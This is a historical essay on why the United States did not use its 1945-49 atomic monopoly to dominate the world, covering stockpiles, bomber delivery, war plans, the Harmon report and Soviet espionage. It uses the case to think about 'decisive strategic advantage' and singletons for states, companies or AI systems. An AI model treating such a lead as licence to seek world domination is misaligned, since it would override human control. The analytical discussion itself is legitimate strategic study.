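# The United States Nuclear Monopoly of 1945 to 1949: Why It Was Not Used to Dominate the World, and What That Suggests about AI

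## What was the American nuclear monopoly, and what would have made it decisive?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945, when it tested the first one in New Mexico, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Historians call these four years the American nuclear monopoly. During that time the two countries went from allies to enemies, and several prominent scientists, generals and intellectuals argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, while it alone had the weapon. President Harry Truman's government did not start such a war. Historians of the Cold War have long asked why, and writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the question more recently because they want to know how a state, a company or an AI system with a comparable lead would behave.

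### The four years

During the Second World War American leaders could not plan around an atomic bomb that might not work. The army told President Franklin Roosevelt not to depend on it, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Cold War*, and American leaders believed they needed Soviet help against both Germany and Japan. On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, set off a plutonium device in a test named Trinity. It released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT (21 kilotons), four times what most of the staff at the Los Alamos laboratory had predicted, according to OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan surrendered on 14 August. Six days later Stalin signed a decree that turned a small Soviet atomic effort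 into a crash programme.

The wartime alliance broke down in stages. In February 1946 the American diplomat George Kennan warned Washington of Soviet ambitions in Europe in his "Long Telegram", and in March Winston Churchill gave his speech about an "iron curtain" across the continent. Negotiations at the United Nations to put atomic energy under international control began that year and failed. In 1947 Truman proposed aid to Greece and Turkey, and his secretary of state, George Marshall, proposed economic aid to Europe. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and two days later the Western powers began to supply the city by air. On 4 April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten western European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty. Gammon, in *The Berlin Airlift*, dates the end of the blockade to 12 May. The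 Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Trinity. The Ford Library Museum puts the yield at between 10 and 20 kilotons.

August 1949 is a slightly artificial end date, because the United States kept a very large superiority after losing its monopoly. The Stanford historian David Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December.

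### How a fission bomb works, and why there were so few

All the bombs of these years were fission bombs, which get their energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits into two roughly equal parts. The parts weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass appears as energy. The split also releases more neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei. If every fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles with each generation. After about eighty doublings, which together take about a millionth of a second, the reaction has split roughly a kilogram of uranium and released enough energy to wreck a city.

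The chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape through the surface of the metal, so a bomb needs a minimum amount of metal, called the critical mass. The designers at Los Alamos found two ways to create a critical mass suddenly. The gun-type bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. The implosion bomb used conventional explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it was dense enough to sustain the reaction. The designers were confident enough in the gun design not to test it before Hiroshima, and they had little choice, since in July 1945 the country had only enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

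The supply of fissile material limited bomb production throughout. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, as Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by exploiting a difference in weight of about one percent. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used three different methods to do it. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made it by exposing uranium to neutrons. Each pound of plutonium required about 4,000 pounds of uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, and more than 80 percent of that went on building and running the plants that made these two materials, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project*.

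The monopoly was an industrial lead as much as a scientific one. After Hiroshima every government knew that a bomb was possible, but the others lacked the plants to produce enriched uranium or plutonium. Even with a proven design, the United States could not build a large arsenal at will, because its supply of these materials limited how many bombs it could make, and the stockpile stayed small for most of the period. The weapons were also far weaker than later ones. The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, had a yield of 10 megatons, nearly five hundred times that of the Trinity test.

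### What "decisive" means

Writers on AI now discuss leads of this kind using terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and whatever else counts, that is sufficient for complete world domination. A country can be the strongest in the world, or the only one with a terrible weapon, and still lack such an advantage. Whether a lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do to everyone else before they catch up, and its length in years is not enough to determine that.

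Such an advantage would make a singleton possible. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself. An American empire over the Soviet Union is therefore only one singleton we can imagine emerging from the late 1940s. An international authority that held the world's only nuclear weapons and could stop anyone else from building them might have been another.

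The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction, and may require that no existing or future attack could unseat the dominant power. In 1945 the United States could certainly destroy some Soviet cities, but that does not mean it could make the Soviet government surrender, control a country of that size, and keep everyone else from building a bomb for as long as its dominance lasted.

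Writers on AI now use both the term and the nuclear comparison. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "decisive strategic advantage" for the position a state might gain through AI-designed weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost every intellectual task) to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

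### What using the monopoly could have meant

People who say the United States did not use its monopoly may mean any of three things, which would have required very different arsenals.

The most ambitious option was to conquer the Soviet Union or disarm it by force. That would have meant winning a war against a state that had just survived the German invasion and had large armies within reach of western Europe. It would also have meant dealing with the country afterwards.

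A narrower aim was to prevent a second nuclear power from appearing. The United States would not have needed to govern Russia, but it would have had to destroy the Soviet atomic programme, frighten Stalin into giving it up, or persuade all the major powers to accept international control. In one respect this was harder than conquest, because the job would never have been finished. Bombed laboratories and factories can be rebuilt, and the Soviet Union was not the only country that could build a bomb. Britain tested one in 1952. The political scientist George Quester, who published a book on the subject in 2000, thought that a war against the Soviet Union would have fallen well short of permanently solving the problem of nuclear weapons, according to *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Kenneth Blackwell's review of the book.

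The least demanding aim was to extract political concessions, such as a better settlement in Germany or eastern Europe, from a Soviet Union that feared the bomb. This required no war, only a threat that Stalin believed, even if it was unspoken. It is also the only aim that Truman's government plainly pursued to some degree. Holloway argues that Truman bombed Japan mainly to force a surrender, but also expected the bomb to help in dealings with Stalin. During the Berlin crisis, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The United States therefore did use its monopoly in diplomacy, and the puzzle is why it did not use it for conquest or prevention.

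A war for either purpose would have been a preventive war, one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack is imminent. A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes an enemy is about to attack, because it has seen signs such as bombers being fuelled. A government that wages preventive war acts instead on a forecast of the balance of power some years ahead, and it picks the date itself. Writers often confuse the two. A library catalogue's description of Quester's *Nuclear monopoly* uses the term "preemptive strike" for the attack the United States did not make before 1949, but a strike on a country that had no atomic bombs and was not about to attack would have been preventive. The distinction matters for understanding how Americans judged the idea at the time, since preemption is much easier to present as self-defence.

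### Would not, or could not

The American nuclear monopoly did not produce a singleton, but that fact alone explains very little. Grace's summary of Bostrom separates the question of whether a leading project obtains a decisive strategic advantage from the question of whether it then uses that advantage to form a singleton. The events of 1945 to 1949 would look broadly similar whether the United States lacked a decisive advantage or had one and didn't use it to form a singleton.

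On one reading, the United States had the advantage, or could have built it, and declined to use it. Quester's explanation is of this kind. According to Blackwell's account of the book, Quester holds that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood, so the obstacle was moral and political, and it lay in Washington. If a democracy *could not* have done it, we can learn something about democracies from the episode, but perhaps not much about dominant powers in general.

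On the rival reading, the United States did not have an advantage that large. Holloway concludes that until about 1950, military planners in Washington and Moscow did not think atomic bombs alone could win a world war. They expected that the bombing would not defeat the Soviet Union, that Soviet armies would push west, and that a long war would follow. The bomb could still be important, and Warren and Siracusa (2021) write in *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly* that all Western military strategies against a Soviet attack relied on the monopoly. But a weapon can be the best available way to deter or survive an invasion without being powerful enough to impose a world government.

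Readers of Grace's post had the same disagreement. One commenter proposed that the United States could have hit Soviet cities with its first few bombs, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and so dominated the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that if it lost a few more cities it would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Neither offered much evidence, but together they identified what the answer depends on: how many bombs there were, how many would have reached their targets, and what the Soviet state would have done next.

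What the case is evidence for depends on which reading is correct. If the bombs could not have won a war, even a government without scruples would have held back once it realized this, so the fact that Truman's government held back is not evidence that it had scruples. The episode is an example of a dominant actor restraining itself only if domination was within reach and the people in charge believed it was. A president who stayed out of a war because he wrongly believed it was unwinnable was being prudent rather than restrained.

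The readings are not clean alternatives, because the size of the arsenal was partly a matter of choice. Hanford had three reactors running by February 1945, but according to the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*, the fourth did not start up until October 1949, two months after the Soviet test. A government set on world domination would presumably have built faster. If the United States lacked the means in 1948, that may be partly because nobody in power had wanted them badly enough in 1945, so the shortage of bombs does not by itself rule out restraint.

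## Could American bombs have defeated the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949?

American bombs alone probably could not have defeated the Soviet Union, and before 1948 they almost certainly could not have. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, when its planners wanted to drop 196. By 1949 it had 170 and could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions. A committee of its own officers concluded that even this would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States might still have won a long war in which the bomb was one weapon among several.

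### The stockpile

The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. It is still the official record, because for the years before 1962 the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) only refers back to the department's December 1993 release. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher numbers.

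| Year | Official total | Built that year | Explosive power (megatons) | NRDC total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 | 369 |

The gap between the official and NRDC figures is mostly due to their dates. The official totals appear to describe the stockpile at the end of June, when the government's financial year ended, while the NRDC's describe the end of December. Every NRDC figure in the table is the average of the official total for that year and the next, rounded up. The NRDC figures are therefore estimates of the stockpile midway between two official counts, not independent evidence. The method probably fails for 1945, because the official figure of two cannot date from June, a month before the first test.

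Counts can also differ because a bomb of this period was a set of parts. Technicians stored the plutonium or uranium core separately from the casing and explosives, so a count of cores may not match the number of bombs a crew could load. The official total for 1947 is thirteen, but in April of that year there were probably only enough parts for seven bombs, and nobody had assembled any. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), which counts cores, puts the 1946 stock at fewer than a dozen. Someone who was there when Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947 recalled that he "looked grim and gray". The armed forces estimated that they needed about four hundred bombs.

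### From a stored bomb to a destroyed city

The army's air arm set up Strategic Air Command in March 1946 for long-range bombing, but the command did not have its own bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, closely guarded the weapons and their assembly, as Battle explains in *Atomic Cowboys* (2026). Each bomb weighed around 10,000 pounds, so only the largest aircraft could carry one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012).

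In a war, crews would have collected the bomb parts from storage sites in the United States and flown them overseas, where specialist teams would have assembled them. The best description of this process dates from just after the monopoly, when Strategic Air Command (1950) briefed air force commanders on its plans. It intended to send five assembly teams to Britain and one to Alaska. Moving the whole force would have taken about 360 flights by large transport aircraft in little more than a week, but the military transport service could provide only about 260. The shortage would have been worse in 1948, when the Berlin airlift was using much of the cargo fleet.

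In 1947 the command had only 22 B-29s that could carry an atomic bomb, according to Battle, and half the men it needed. General Curtis LeMay took over in October 1948, dismissed most of the senior officers and began intensive training. Spare parts were so short that only 44 percent of the command's aircraft were ready for combat during 1949. By April 1950 it had 512 bombers, half of them equipped for atomic bombs.

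The B-29 could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back. Planners therefore relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and Okinawa, and air force leaders privately accepted that crews would have to fly one-way missions to some targets. Many of the bases were poor. Three of the eight British airfields in the 1950 plan had 6,000-foot runways, which were too short for the B-29 and barely long enough for its successor, the B-50. Their air defences amounted to a few machine guns. The B-36, which entered service in 1948, could attack from North America, but it could not operate from Alaska in midwinter because of the cold.

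Crews also had to know where their targets were. By 1947 the air force had a list of more than 5,000 possible targets around the world, about 4,000 of them industrial sites in the Soviet Union. Many entries were out of date or impossible to locate. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, Battle writes, and much of what it knew came from interviews with former soldiers who had fought there. Even in April 1950, Strategic Air Command had the information it needed to attack only 60 of the 123 targets in its war plan. Aircraft would have to photograph the other 63 after the war started. The command thought it needed at least four reconnaissance wings to do this, and it had the equivalent of one.

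Aiming was another weak point, because the crews would bomb by radar from above 25,000 feet. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aiming point within which half the bombs fall. If the errors follow a normal distribution in every direction, the chance that a bomb falls within a distance *R* of the aiming point is

1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²)

Strategic Air Command gave the bomb a damage radius of 5,000 feet. Its crews practiced over American cities, with good maps and no enemy fire. In 1949 the typical error on a crew's first run at an unfamiliar target was about 5,000 feet, which gives a 50 percent chance of landing a bomb within the damage radius. In the worst exercises, early that year, errors ran to 8,000 or 10,000 feet, and a typical error of 9,000 feet gives a 19 percent chance. By April 1950 the command had reduced the error to around 2,500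 feet, which raises the chance to 94 percent.

American planners thought the Soviet Union might have 15,000 anti-aircraft guns, but they had no idea how good the gunners were. Strategic Air Command planned to overwhelm the defences. In its 1950 plan for the first strike, 201 bombers from Britain would cross the Soviet border at the same time from the north-west and the south-west to attack 26 target areas, while ten B-36s from North America attacked six more. Each bomber carrying an atomic bomb would fly with two to four others to confuse the defenders. The command wanted fighter escorts for parts of the route but had no fighters with the range, and it rated its radar jamming at about 35 percent effective.

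### The war plans

The planners who began work in 1946 did not know how many bombs existed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the armed services' first joint plan called for B-29s to drop 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, with losses of up to 35 percent, but there were only nine bombs. When planners drew up the Broiler plan a year later, they assumed they would have at least 100, but in June 1948 there were about 50.

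| Plan | Date | Atomic attack | Expected course of the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joint plan | 1946 | 196 bombs on 20 cities | Bombers cripple Soviet industry after an attack on an American ally |
| Pincher | 1946–47 | No detailed target list | Soviet armies overrun most of Europe; a gradual American build-up follows |
| Broiler | 1947–48 | 34 bombs on 24 cities, repeated if necessary | Western Europe and the Middle East fall; no ground offensive for at least ten months |
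| Halfmoon | May 1948 | 70 bombs in the opening attacks | Allied troops retreat to the Rhine, then to the ports; bombing starts by day 15 |
| Trojan | January 1949 | 133 or 147 bombs on 70 cities | As Halfmoon, with most of the stockpile gone by day 30 |
| Offtackle | 1949–50 | 220 bombs on 104 cities | About 6,000 flights in the opening phase, with nearly all the atomic strikes in the first month |

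Pincher was more a series of studies than a single plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 133 bombs for Trojan, and Battle gives 147. The planners had set some bombs aside for Soviet atomic installations, which may explain the difference.

The changing number of bombs in the war plans is weak evidence of how many it would have taken to beat the Soviet Union, because once the planners had better information, they fitted the attack to the stockpile. Trojan would have used most of the 170 bombs available in 1949, and Offtackle most of the 299 available in 1950. The United States had more bombs in 1949 than its war plan required, but that does not show it had enough to win.

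These were all plans for a war that the Soviet Union started, and all of them continued past the bombing. According to Kenneth Condit's official history *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1996), Broiler's planners had no political guidance and set their own war aims, which were to force the Soviet Union back at least to its 1939 borders and make it give up aggression. They expected to begin recovering the Middle East after ten months and could not predict how the final campaign would go.

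Some of the most senior officers doubted that the strategy would work. In April 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, objected that a revised version of Broiler gave up western Europe without a struggle. He argued that the bombers would have to fly extreme distances against heavy opposition, and that if they failed, the United States would have lost so much territory and so many allies that victory would be very uncertain. Denfeld had a motive to criticize the plan, since the navy and the air force were competing for the same money. But General Carl Spaatz, the air force's commander, defended the plan as a short-term emergency measure, pending revisions, and did not reply that bombing alone would win.

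### Who would have held western Europe?

The planners gave up western Europe because the United States had sent most of its forces home. According to Battle, the air force had shrunk from 230 groups to 55 by 1947, and it rated two of those as operationally effective. Truman's budget proposal of January 1950 provided for ten army divisions. Pincher estimated that the Soviet Union could field 113 divisions and its allies another 84, against 17 from the West. These counts exaggerate the imbalance, because Soviet divisions were smaller than American ones and many were under strength in peacetime. Even after a large adjustment for this, the western armies would have been heavily outnumbered.

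American and British intelligence officers estimated that this army would reach the Rhine in five to ten days, the Somme in fifteen to twenty, and the Pyrenees and the Atlantic by day 60. In Halfmoon, the first atomic strikes might not have come until day 15, when Soviet troops would already have been approaching the Somme. The officers' estimate left out the effect of atomic bombing because nobody had told them what the bombers were going to do. But bombing steelworks and refineries takes time to affect soldiers at the front, who begin a war with stocks of fuel and ammunition.

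The bomb therefore could not have protected western Europe from invasion once a war began, although fear of it might have prevented the war. An American government considering attacking first had to expect that its allies would suffer for it. Most of the bombers would fly from British airfields, which would also come under heavy attack if Soviet troops reached the Channel.

### The Harmon report

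In October 1948 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. Harmon, Rice and colleagues submitted their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), on 12 May, three and a half months before the first Soviet atomic test.

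The Harmon committee was instructed to assume that every bomb in the Trojan war plan would reach its target. According to the National Archives copy of its report, the committee also assumed that half the bombs would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, which was better than many crews managed in exercises that year. On these assumptions, it expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million in seventy cities with a combined population of about 28 million.

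The committee expected some industries to suffer far more than the average, with severe damage to 60 to 75 percent of oil refining, 70 to 95 percent of the production of high-grade aviation fuel, and 65 to 80 percent of the production of aircraft engines. Raw steel would lose 35 to 50 percent. Electric power would hardly suffer, and unskilled workers could quickly repair most of the damage to railway lines. The committee thought the Soviet Union would have great difficulty restoring production, but noted that Germany had kept up its output of essential weapons, and even raised it, until Allied bombing became overwhelming in 1944.

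They wrote that the atomic offensive "would not, per se, bring about capitulation", and that it would not critically weaken the Soviet leadership's hold on the people. It would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel and equipment would progressively weaken it after that.

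The industrial estimates rested on target folders and damage data, but Harmon's committee warned that its figures were unrealistically precise. The prediction about Soviet morale rested on much weaker evidence, namely studies of Soviet society and interviews with people who knew the country, including a recent American ambassador to Moscow. In July 1949 the Joint Chiefs generally agreed with the committee's conclusions, but called the psychological ones "informed opinions" on a controversial subject.

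Japan, the obvious counterexample, surrendered eight days after Hiroshima, but by then it had lost its navy, American bombers had burned most of its large cities, and the Soviet Union had just entered the war against it. The Soviet Union in 1949 would have been at the start of a war, with its army advancing. Its war with Germany also supports the committee. It lost about 27 million people, ten times the committee's estimate for the atomic offensive, and kept fighting. But those losses came over four years, and nobody knows how a government would react to losing seventy cities in thirty days.

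Even so, the report called the bomb the only means of quickly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet war effort, and judged the advantages of using it early to be "transcending". The committee also thought the bombing would cause a psychological crisis that the Allies could exploit, but only if they followed it up at once with armed forces and propaganda. The United States had no army in Europe that could have done this, and Broiler's planners had not expected a ground offensive for at least ten months.

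### How many bombs would have arrived?

The committee members knew that full delivery was only an assumption, so they also estimated deaths for partial delivery. They expected about 750,000 if a quarter of the bombs arrived, 1.5 million if half did, and 2.25 million if three quarters did.

Forrestal had his own doubts about delivery, and in December 1948 the Pentagon created the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group to study such questions. Its first report examined Offtackle. According to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*, the group briefed the cabinet on 23 January 1950 and had found several deficiencies that would prevent the air force from carrying out the plan. According to Battle, Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights that Offtackle required, even with first call on transport aircraft, and would lose half of its bombers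 in a daylight raid or a third at night.

These losses do not tell us directly how many bombs would have missed. A bomber that the enemy shoots down on the way home has already dropped its bomb. In the other direction, a bomber that survives may have failed to find the city. A rough calculation can at least show the range. The number of bombs on target is

bombs in stock × share usable × share delivered

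A bomb counts as usable if a team can assemble it and load it onto a working aircraft, at a base within range, during the first weeks of the war. The evaluation group found that the command could support a third of the planned flights, which suggests a low estimate of about 35 percent for the share of bombs that were usable.

The high estimate is 85 percent, since commanders would have given the atomic carriers priority over everything else. The low estimate for delivery is 30 percent, which assumes that defenders shoot down half the bombers before they reach the target and that 60 percent of the rest find and hit it. The high estimate for delivery is 75 percent, which assumes that the bombers attack at night, that half of the losses happen on the way home, and that nine in ten of the remaining crews hit their targets.

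| | 1946 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs in stock | 9 | 170 |
| Usable (35–85%) | 3–8 | 60–145 |
| Delivered (30–75% of those) | 1–6 | 18–108 |
| Bombs in the war plan | 196 | 133 |
| Cities in the war plan | 20 | 70 |

The ranges are judgements, and the 1946 column is generous because it relies on evidence from 1949 and 1950, when the force was better trained and had more aircraft. Even by these estimates, the United States could have destroyed only parts of a few Soviet cities in 1946, and it would then have had almost no atomic bombs left.

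For 1949, scaling the Harmon committee's figures gives between about 400,000 and 2.4 million deaths, depending on the assumptions. An attack at the low end would have been a catastrophe for the cities it hit but would have done limited damage to the Soviet war effort. An attack at the high end would have been close to the one the committee studied, which its members did not expect to force a surrender.

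### Would later production have won the war?

An advocate of war could reply that the United States could have kept building and dropping bombs after the first month, while the Soviet Union had none to drop in return.

Defeating the Soviet Union with atomic bombs would have been very slow in 1946. The United States built seven bombs that year and four the next. At the delivery rates above, between zero and three of the four bombs built in 1947 would have hit their targets. War would have given production a higher priority, but American Diplomacy notes that in 1946 technical trouble threatened to close part of the Hanford plant, and new reactors take time to build. A war that began in 1946 would have been conventional for at least its first two years.

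The argument that American bombs could have defeated the Soviet Union is much stronger for 1949. American factories built 123 bombs that year, or about ten a month, so another one to six would have reached their targets each month. Later attacks might also have been easier. If the first raids had destroyed most Soviet aviation fuel production, the shortage would eventually have grounded Soviet fighters, and repair crews would have struggled to rebuild refineries between attacks.

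The United States might have run out of bombers before it ran out of bombs. A force that loses a third of its aircraft on each raid has about 30 percent of them left after three raids, and one that loses half has 12.5 percent. The air force had old B-29s in storage, but it was already taking some of them apart for spare parts. The campaign also depended on keeping the British bases. Strategic Air Command expected to finish its planned 1950 attack in thirty days only if those bases "remain tenable".

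Harmon and colleagues cite an estimate that 2,700 tons of ordinary bombs could do the same damage as one Nagasaki-type bomb. By that measure, the 133 bombs in Trojan equalled about 360,000 tons, less than a fifth of the nearly two million tons that the Allies dropped on targets in Axis Europe during the Second World War. The true gap was smaller, because much of the Allied tonnage fell outside cities and the atomic attack would have been far more concentrated in time. Still, despite the conventional bombing, Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun it.

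The United States probably would have won eventually through repeated strikes if the war had begun in 1948 or 1949 and the American public had been willing to continue it. The Soviet Union could not invade North America, and its industry would have shrunk while American industry grew. But victory would have taken years of attrition, with much of Europe under Soviet occupation in the meantime.

A surprise American attack would have gone better than the war plans suggest. The government could have assembled the bombs and prepared the bases beforehand, which would have raised the share of usable bombs towards the top of the range. But the government could not have forced the Soviet army out of Germany, and it would have needed Britain to agree, or at least stay silent, while the bombers gathered there.

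### Destroying cities, winning a war and occupying a country

Even victory in a long war would not by itself have given the United States control over what the Soviet Union did afterwards.

The National Security Council, which advised Truman on foreign and military policy, had set out American aims if war came, including ending Soviet rule outside Russia's borders and ensuring that no later Russian government had the military power for aggression. Bombers could not inspect factories or replace officials, so soldiers would have had to do that on the ground. They would have had to cover the largest country in the world, and the army had only about ten divisions.

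Occupying the Soviet Union would not necessarily have required conquering it first. American troops entered Japan without a fight because its government had surrendered and told its people to cooperate. If bombing could have made the Soviet leadership do the same, ten divisions might have achieved a lot. The case that the bomb was decisive therefore depends mainly on Stalin's government surrendering under bombardment, which the Harmon committee thought it would not do.

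Air attacks could not have achieved even the narrower aim of preventing a Soviet bomb. The committee reported that too little was confirmed about Soviet atomic installations, whose locations Moscow kept secret, to assign targets to any of the bombs reserved for them. It also had no evidence that attacks on the seventy cities, which could have killed 2.7 million people, would by chance destroy a significant part of the Soviet atomic programme.

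## How did the Soviet Union get a bomb in four years, and what did Washington expect?

The Soviet Union had good nuclear physicists before the war, and after Hiroshima Stalin gave them a huge workforce and a stolen American design. Without the espionage, they would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 instead of August 1949. Five days before the test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

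### From a small laboratory to a crash programme

Soviet physicists began work on fission about as early as anyone. Leningrad had the first cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments) in continental Europe, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, and in April 1940 the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a committee on uranium. By 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile uranium. They relied on an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The work stopped when Germany invaded.

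In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the British government's secret MAUD report, which concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Moscow did not act on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet police and intelligence services, suspected a trap. The physicist Georgii Flerov reached the same conclusion as the British without help from spies. He noticed that American journals had stopped discussing fission, inferred that the Americans were working on it in secret, and wrote to Stalin (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, 2011).

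Stalin ordered a research project on 28 September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it a few months later. Kurchatov doubted that it could produce anything in time for the war. Holloway estimates that it employed no more than about a thousand people in early 1945. In May, with Germany defeated, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more staff for the main laboratory.

The decree of 20 August 1945 put a special committee in charge of the project and created a directorate to build and manage the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 searched for or mined it in the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction, and about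 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants.

Beria ran the project and trusted nobody in it. He had parallel laboratories check each other's results, kept a group of German scientists at work as a backup, and put a police representative in every plant. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running.

### Uranium, plutonium and the test

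A shortage of uranium delayed the project more than physics did. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where to get enough. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known deposits, as the Princeton historian Michael Gordin told the Carnegie Council (2010). Khariton went to look for uranium in Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt. Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first reactor. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany.

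A plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, turned ore into uranium metal with the help of the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl. A reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the southern Urals, then made plutonium from the metal, though technical problems forced the operators to shut it down for a time. The separate effort to enrich uranium produced no weapons-grade material until 1951, so the first bomb had to use plutonium. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

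The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb by 1947, so in Moscow the project looked about two years late.

The sites were thousands of kilometres apart, which would have made the programme hard to destroy from the air. In *The Franck Report* (1945), a memorandum to the American secretary of war, James Franck and six other Manhattan Project scientists had warned that the Soviet Union had immense space over which to disperse its vital industries and a government that could order the dispersal.

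American intelligence located some of the sites. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that a German physicist described the uranium work at Elektrostal after returning from a job interview in the Soviet Union in 1946. Agents also traced German scientists to a research institute at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Bombing Elektrostal before the Chelyabinsk reactor had its fuel would have delayed the bomb. But the scientists and the mines would have survived, and the Soviets could have built another plant anywhere in the country.

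### How much time did the spies save?

By Gordin's count, Soviet agents obtained about a thousand pages of relevant material from the Manhattan Project. The most valuable information came independently from two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who told Moscow that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, which start the chain reaction before the bomb's two pieces of plutonium have come together, and the bomb fizzles. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to measure, so without the warning they might have discovered the problem, and begun designing an implosion bomb, only after their own reactor had made some.

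Historians disagree about how much of the design the spies supplied. Gordin says they gave the basic idea of implosion, without scales or formulas. Holloway thinks Fuchs sent a rather detailed description, and Khariton's ability to copy the American bomb supports Holloway.

Estimates of the time espionage saved run from a few months to a few years. Holloway's view is "months or even years", according to a profile by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test and cites Holloway's book, puts it at a year or two. Gordin believes the Soviet Union would probably have managed "in not much longer" using public information alone. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Haynes have since identified a fourth Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S.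 Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). When they published, they were still waiting for files that would show what work he had done, so his case does not yet change the estimates.

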